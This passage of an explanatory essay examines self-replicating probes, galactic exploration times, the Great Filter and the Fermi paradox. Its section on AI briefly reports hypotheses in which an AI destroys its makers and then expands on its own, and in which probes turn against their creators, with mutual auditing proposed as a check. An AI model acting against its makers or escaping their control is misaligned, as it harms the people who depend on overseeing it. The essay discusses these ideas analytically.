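The stars in the model also stay fixed, while a real star moving at 30 km/s travels 100 light-years, half the width of the box, in a million years. It would cross the box several times during the 5 to 10 million years of a powered run. A probe with a top speed of 9 km/s could not catch such a star if it were moving away. The probe would have to wait for one to approach, and its engines would then be too weak to match the star's speed and stop there.

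However, stellar motion could also shorten the exploration. Passing stars bring new targets within reach, and a probe that has stopped at a star moves with it at 30 km/s without using fuel. Forgan and colleagues note that journeys would be shorter between approaching stars and longer between separating ones, and they recommend studying the effect. For very slow probes, stellar motion could save more time than it adds. Removing the race conditions that delay the last 1 per cent of visits would also shorten the model's times, whereas using a realistic stellar density would lengthen them.

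The assumption that probes can gather building materials in flight is the hardest to defend. If a copy has the mass of Voyager, about 800 kg, and the gas between the stars contains one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a probe needs a scoop of 28 km², about 6 km across, to gather that mass over a trip of 1.8 light-years. Over the more realistic distance of 4.2 light-years, it needs 12 km². But this gas is nearly all hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for a spacecraft. Heavier elements make up only 1 or 2 per cent of its mass, so collecting 800 kg of them on the shorter trip would take a scoop of roughly 2,000 km², about 50 km across.

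Gathering the gas would also slow the probe down, which the model omits. A coasting probe that collects its own mass in nearly stationary gas, enough for a copy, loses half its speed because it shares its momentum with the gas. If this happens on every trip and the probe gains at most 60 km/s at every star, it can never exceed about 120 km/s, far below 0.01c. Even if every slingshot were perfect, its average speed would be about 80 km/s, and crossing the Galaxy would take some 370 million years. Slingshots would still make it about nine times faster than a powered probe.

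A probe could instead stop to mine asteroids or comets, as Freitas proposed, but it would lose all the speed it had built up and have to start again at 9 km/s. A fleet could reduce these losses by making copies at only some stars.

### What better engines would change

These objections show that probes launched at Voyager's speed are unlikely to explore the Galaxy in 10 million years with the help of ordinary stars, but they don't rule out exploring it in that time by other means. A probe whose engines reach 0.01c can cross the Galaxy in 10 million years without slingshots, and one that reaches 0.1c, the speed Bjørk assumed, can do it in 1 million. Such probes can also stop wherever they find materials and leave again in any direction at full speed.

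Nobody has built such an engine. Bringing 800 kg to 0.01c takes about 3.6×10¹⁵ joules, close to the energy of a one-megaton bomb, and 0.1c takes a hundred times as much. The probe must also brake at its destination and carry or collect its fuel.

Light sails could avoid some of these difficulties. Heller, Hippke and Kervella (2017), in *Optimized Trajectories to the Nearest Stars Using Lightweight High-Velocity Photon Sails*, simulated a sail that uses the pressure of starlight to brake and steer. A sail arriving at Alpha Centauri A at 17,050 km/s could turn by 19 degrees while losing about half its speed. At that arrival speed, the gravity of a Sun-like star alone could turn it by less than a tenth of a degree. But the simulated sail, with an area of about 100,000 square metres, carries a payload of one gram, far too little for any known design of a self-replicating machine.

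For probes this fast, the time spent building copies begins to matter. Crossing the Galaxy from star to neighbouring star takes about 24,000 trips. A pause of 100 years at each stop adds 2.4 million years, and a pause of 1,000 years adds 24 million. The leading probes could avoid most of this delay by making longer trips and leaving the stars in between to their copies.

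## What does a short exploration time imply for the Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and expansion by AI?

### The argument in four premises

With self-replicating probes, the Fermi argument has four premises:

1. A civilization can build a probe that copies itself.
2. One launch, anywhere in the Galaxy, is enough for probes to reach every star.
3. Exploration takes much less time than civilizations have had.
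4. There are no probes in the Solar System.

If all four are true, nobody in the Galaxy has launched such a probe, except perhaps very recently. Hart's conclusion that there are no other civilizations also assumes that at least one would have chosen to launch a probe. Robert Freitas made this objection in 1985. According to Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, he argued that the paradox is not a formal contradiction because it assumes that aliens would certainly launch probes, that the probes would be here today and that humans would have noticed them.

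Nicholson and Forgan's simulation supports only the premise about time. They conclude that their times for both powered and slingshot fleets are orders of magnitude shorter than the age of the Earth, which they say proves that the question behind the paradox is "well-posed". But the powered fleet's time is not orders of magnitude shorter, because that fleet could need 3.3 billion years to cross the Galaxy, about three-quarters of the Earth's age.

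Hart objected that explanations based on choice must hold for every civilization. Forgan adds that civilizations are rarely united, and that once technology is advanced enough, a small group could build a fleet illegally, so a ban would have to stop every such group too.

### How much the exploration time matters

The last column of the table gives the chance that no probes have reached the Sun if civilizations have launched them independently and at a constant rate, with an average of three launches over the past 5 billion years. In this calculation, probes from each launch need the full exploration time to reach the Sun, so the window for arrivals is 5 billion years minus the exploration time.

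| Exploration time | Window for arrivals | Chance of no arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 4.99 billion years | 5% |
| 100 million years | 4.90 billion years | 5% |
| 300 million years | 4.70 billion years | 6% |
| 3.3 billion years | 1.70 billion years | 36% |

According to Nicholson and Forgan, slingshots cut the exploration time from 100 million to 10 million years, which lengthens the window by less than 2 per cent. A cut from 3.3 billion to 10 million years nearly triples the window and makes the absence of probes much more surprising. Slingshots therefore matter mainly if probes cannot go faster than Voyager under their own power.

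Even then, the motion of the stars might account for most of the expansion. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modelled settlements that move with their stars and send ships to any suitable system within range. The frontier crossed the Galaxy within about 300 million years, even with slow ships, because the stars carried settlements forward. By comparison, a time of 10 million years lengthens the window by only 6 per cent. But their ships have to stop at each star, which a probe limited to 9 km/s could seldom do.

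A short exploration time also strengthens Hart's argument that it would be too great a coincidence for every visitor to still be on the way. If exploration takes 10 million years, only one launch in 500 from the past 5 billion years would be recent enough for its probes to still be travelling. Forgan considers whether outbursts from the black hole at the Galaxy's centre could have held back intelligent life everywhere until recently, but their radiation would affect life only within about 10,000 light-years, a tenth of the Galaxy's width.

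### Probes that pass by or stay hidden

Slingshot probes save time by never braking, so they don't stay at the stars they visit. Forgan and colleagues concede that probes which fly past stars without leaving significant evidence "would not affect Fermi's Paradox at all". At 0.01c, a probe would cross the Solar System's planetary region in about five weeks, possibly millions of years before there were astronomers to see it.

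They answer that each probe could leave a beacon or other artefact behind. But a beacon released in flight moves at the same speed as the probe, so it would need its own way of braking. At 300 km/s, it would have to slow down by more than 30 times the probe's launch speed. The estimate of 10 million years therefore applies to probes that fly past the Sun, and probes that stop here could take much longer unless they had better engines.

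The implications also depend on how long evidence of a visit lasts. Nicholson and Forgan cite Cotta and Morales's estimate that, if the evidence lasts a million years, 100 to 1,000 civilizations could be exploring with fleets of fixed size without humans expecting to see any sign of them. If it lasts 100 million years, the limit falls to about 10.

Another reply is that probes are in the Solar System but nobody has found them. Hart's Fact A is about visitors on Earth, so it doesn't rule out a small, inactive machine on an asteroid, which would be very hard to detect. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, thinks that signs of asteroid mining would be difficult to tell from the effects of natural processes, and that the Moon would be a better base for manufacturing. A probe could build nuclear reactors there from lunar materials, leaving unusual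 ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium isotopes, which we could search for. It might also have buried artefacts on the Moon in exchange for the resources it used, for a species to find once its technology was advanced enough.

The isotope test is the more useful of these proposals because it could detect a by-product of industry even if the probe wasn't designed to be found. Finding nothing would still rule out only probes that had built such reactors on the Moon.

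Forgan notes that there are fewer and fewer places where a probe could hide. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, adds that hidden probes can explain the silence only if every old civilization kept its machines below detection limits and avoided large-scale use of resources. This is a good objection if there have been many civilizations, but the probes of a single civilization could easily be small and inactive, and nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to exclude them.

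### Predators and empty regions

Copying errors might turn some probes into predators that take the materials they need from other probes. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand raised this possibility in 2005, and it might explain the silence if the predators left few probes to find. Forgan tested it with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use to model predators and prey. In his model, the number of prey probes, *R*, and predator probes, *P*, around a single star change as

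d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *dRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *b′RP* − *d′P*.

Here *b* is the rate at which prey copy themselves, *K* is the number of prey the star's resources can support, and *d* sets how quickly predators destroy them. Predators multiply at a rate that depends on *b′* and the supply of prey, and die at the rate *d′*. Forgan solved the equations for 500 stars in the Galactic habitable zone, with both kinds of probe travelling between them.

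In the simplest runs, the predator and prey populations rise and fall before settling. For a single star, the equations give a steady population of *d′*/*b′* prey, which is 1,000 probes with Forgan's values. The star could support 20,000, so the predators reduce the prey by 95 per cent but still leave a large number. When growth rates or resources vary from star to star, the populations keep fluctuating, but many prey survive. Forgan concludes that predators do not solve the Fermi paradox.

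Nobody knows realistic values for any of these rates, and equations of this kind can't show a small population dying out by chance. But predators would also have to catch the probes at the frontier. Nicholson and Forgan cite Keith Wiley's argument that this would be difficult, because these probes are always moving outwards and the predators are no faster. Probes that stay behind in explored regions would be easier to catch.

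Settlements could also die out and leave parts of the Galaxy empty. In the model by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the share of suitable systems that are occupied settles at

*X* = 1 − *T*ₗ/*T*ₛ,

where *T*ₛ is the average lifetime of a settlement and *T*ₗ is the average time it needs to launch a ship to another suitable system. If settlements last a million years and launch every 500,000, half the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If they die before they can launch, none are.

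Chance clusters of suitable systems can keep resettling one another while the space around them stays empty. In one simulation with such clusters, a system had an 89 per cent chance of going at least a million years without being settled. Earth could be in one of the empty regions. It could also have had settlers long ago, since a settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended 4 billion years ago would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks.

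Kipping notes that machines depend less on habitability, so they would be less likely to leave such gaps. Ellery adds that the fleet keeps expanding as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. If each probe works for a million years and launches a copy every century, the same formula gives an occupied share of 99.99 per cent. Gaps are therefore a weak reply to Tipler's argument about machines, though a good one to Hart's argument about colonists.

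### The Great Filter

If none of these replies works, something must prevent civilizations from launching probes. The economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter in a 1998 essay. Dead matter must go through many steps, including the origin of life, complex cells, tool-using animals, advanced technology and the expansion itself, to become a civilization that visibly expands through space. Since no civilization seems to have completed them all, Hanson reasons that at least one step must be extremely improbable.

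If each of *N* stars has a small chance *p* of producing an expansion that would have reached Earth by now, the chance that none has reached it is about e^(−*pN*). With 100 billion stars, an absence of arrivals is likely only if *p* is well below one in 100 billion. Faster exploration gives more launches time to arrive, so launches must be rarer to keep *p* that low. In the earlier example, cutting the exploration time from 3.3 billion to 10 million years makes the filter about three times stronger.

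The exploration time does not show which step is improbable. The origin of life could be so rare that it has happened only once in the Galaxy, in which case humans have already passed the filter. Life could also be common and almost every civilization could destroy itself, which would mean the filter is still ahead of us.

Self-replicating probes limit how far ahead of us the Great Filter can lie. Ellery argues that a disaster after a civilization launches its probes cannot explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, because the probes would continue without their makers. A filter in humanity's future would therefore have to act before the first successful launch. Ivliev guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years from being able to run self-sustaining industry in space and send probes to nearby stars.

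In 2008, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Hanson's argument to explain why he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. If life had arisen independently on Mars, the origin of life could hardly be the improbable step, so the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

Suppose the filter is equally likely to be the origin of life, the evolution of complex life or a future disaster. Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the origin of life as the filter and raise the chance of a future disaster from one-third to one-half. Finding complex life that arose independently would be worse news, since only the future disaster would be left.

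In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord questioned whether the silence needs a special explanation. As Ivliev summarizes their argument, the biological uncertainties are so large that humans could plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. Multiplying best guesses together hides this possibility.

For example, suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization is equally likely to be one in 100 million or one in 100 trillion. In a Galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilizations is 1,000 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. There is therefore about a 50 per cent chance that the Galaxy has no civilizations at all, even though the average of the two cases, about 500, makes the silence look very strange. Finding no probes would be good evidence for the second case. A short exploration time strengthens that evidence, but it does not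 create a paradox, because the second case was already as likely as the first.

### Would an AI expand?

AI comes into the argument because a probe light-years from home must run itself. Even at the nearest star, it would wait more than eight years for a reply from home. Ellery concludes that any contact within the Solar System would probably be with a machine.

The astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that AI is the Great Filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes his idea that advanced AI could limit the lifetime of any technological civilization. In Ivliev's account, the danger is that AI develops before a civilization has established itself on more than one planet.

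The main objection to Garrett's explanation is that an AI that destroyed its makers might launch probes itself, which would leave the silence just as puzzling. The explanation works if the AI is dangerous but cannot survive alone, for example because it starts a war that destroys the industry it depends on. It also works if the surviving AI has no reason to leave home, but this has to be true of almost every such AI.

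In 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested why an AI might not spread through the Galaxy. According to Ivliev, Popov expects civilizations to become so complex that they hand major decisions to AI. A rational AI would reject expansion if the wish for it comes mainly from prestige or romance.

Ivliev replies that the rational choice depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wants to preserve life or knowledge has a reason to keep copies around other stars, where a disaster at home cannot reach them. He writes the condition for sending them as *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of such a disaster, *V* is the value of what would be lost and *c* is the cost of the programme. He considers the cost very low. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5×10¹³ joules, about as much as a square kilometre of collectors near Earth receives from sunlight in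 nine hours. Launching one probe a year to each of the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light-years in turn would take 10,000 years.

This condition leaves out the chance that the copies fail and the danger that they turn against their makers. To address the danger, Ivliev proposes limiting replication and having the probes audit one another. His stronger point is that Popov's explanation requires every AI to reject expansion, whatever its goals, while a single exception could fill a large region with probes.

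Ivliev expects the expansion to be quiet, with small probes, little waste heat and few signals. He nevertheless takes the lack of any known artefact as evidence that no old civilization near enough to reach the Solar System ever reached this stage. The first claim weakens the second, because quieter probes would be harder to find.

### From the Galaxy to the universe

If probes can cross a galaxy quickly, they may also have had time to reach others. Kipping extends the argument to the whole universe with a three-parameter model: how often a galaxy launches probes, how fast they spread and when the first launches become possible. In the model, the probes from each launch spread out in a sphere that grows at a constant speed while the universe expands. They transform every galaxy they reach so that it no longer produces observers.

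The share of galaxies filled by now is 1 − e^(−*X*), where *X* is the average number of launches that were early and close enough to have reached a given galaxy, including launches from within it. Half are filled when *X* is 0.69. For probes that travel at 0.1c, this takes only about one launch per million galaxies if launches were possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, or one per 240,000 if they started at 7.3 billion years. For probes that travel at close to the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies is enough.

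One launch per million galaxies is one per 10¹⁷ stars. If the silence means that the true rate is lower than this, the filter must be about a million times stronger than the Galaxy alone requires. This effect is far larger than that of slingshots, but it depends heavily on the probes' speed. The number of launches that can reach a galaxy from outside rises with the cube of that speed, so at 0.01c half-filling the universe would take about one launch per thousand galaxies. At Voyager's speed, other galaxies would make practically no difference.

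Kipping also explains that the silence may be weaker evidence than it seems, because observers can arise only where probes have not arrived. Humans would therefore find themselves in an untouched region even if probes had filled 99.9 per cent of the universe. Another approach, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers. If civilizations and launches become common together, the number of observers is highest when probes have filled about 63 per cent of the universe. Under the self-indication assumption, launches would therefore be rare in any one galaxy but common across the universe. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning is correct.
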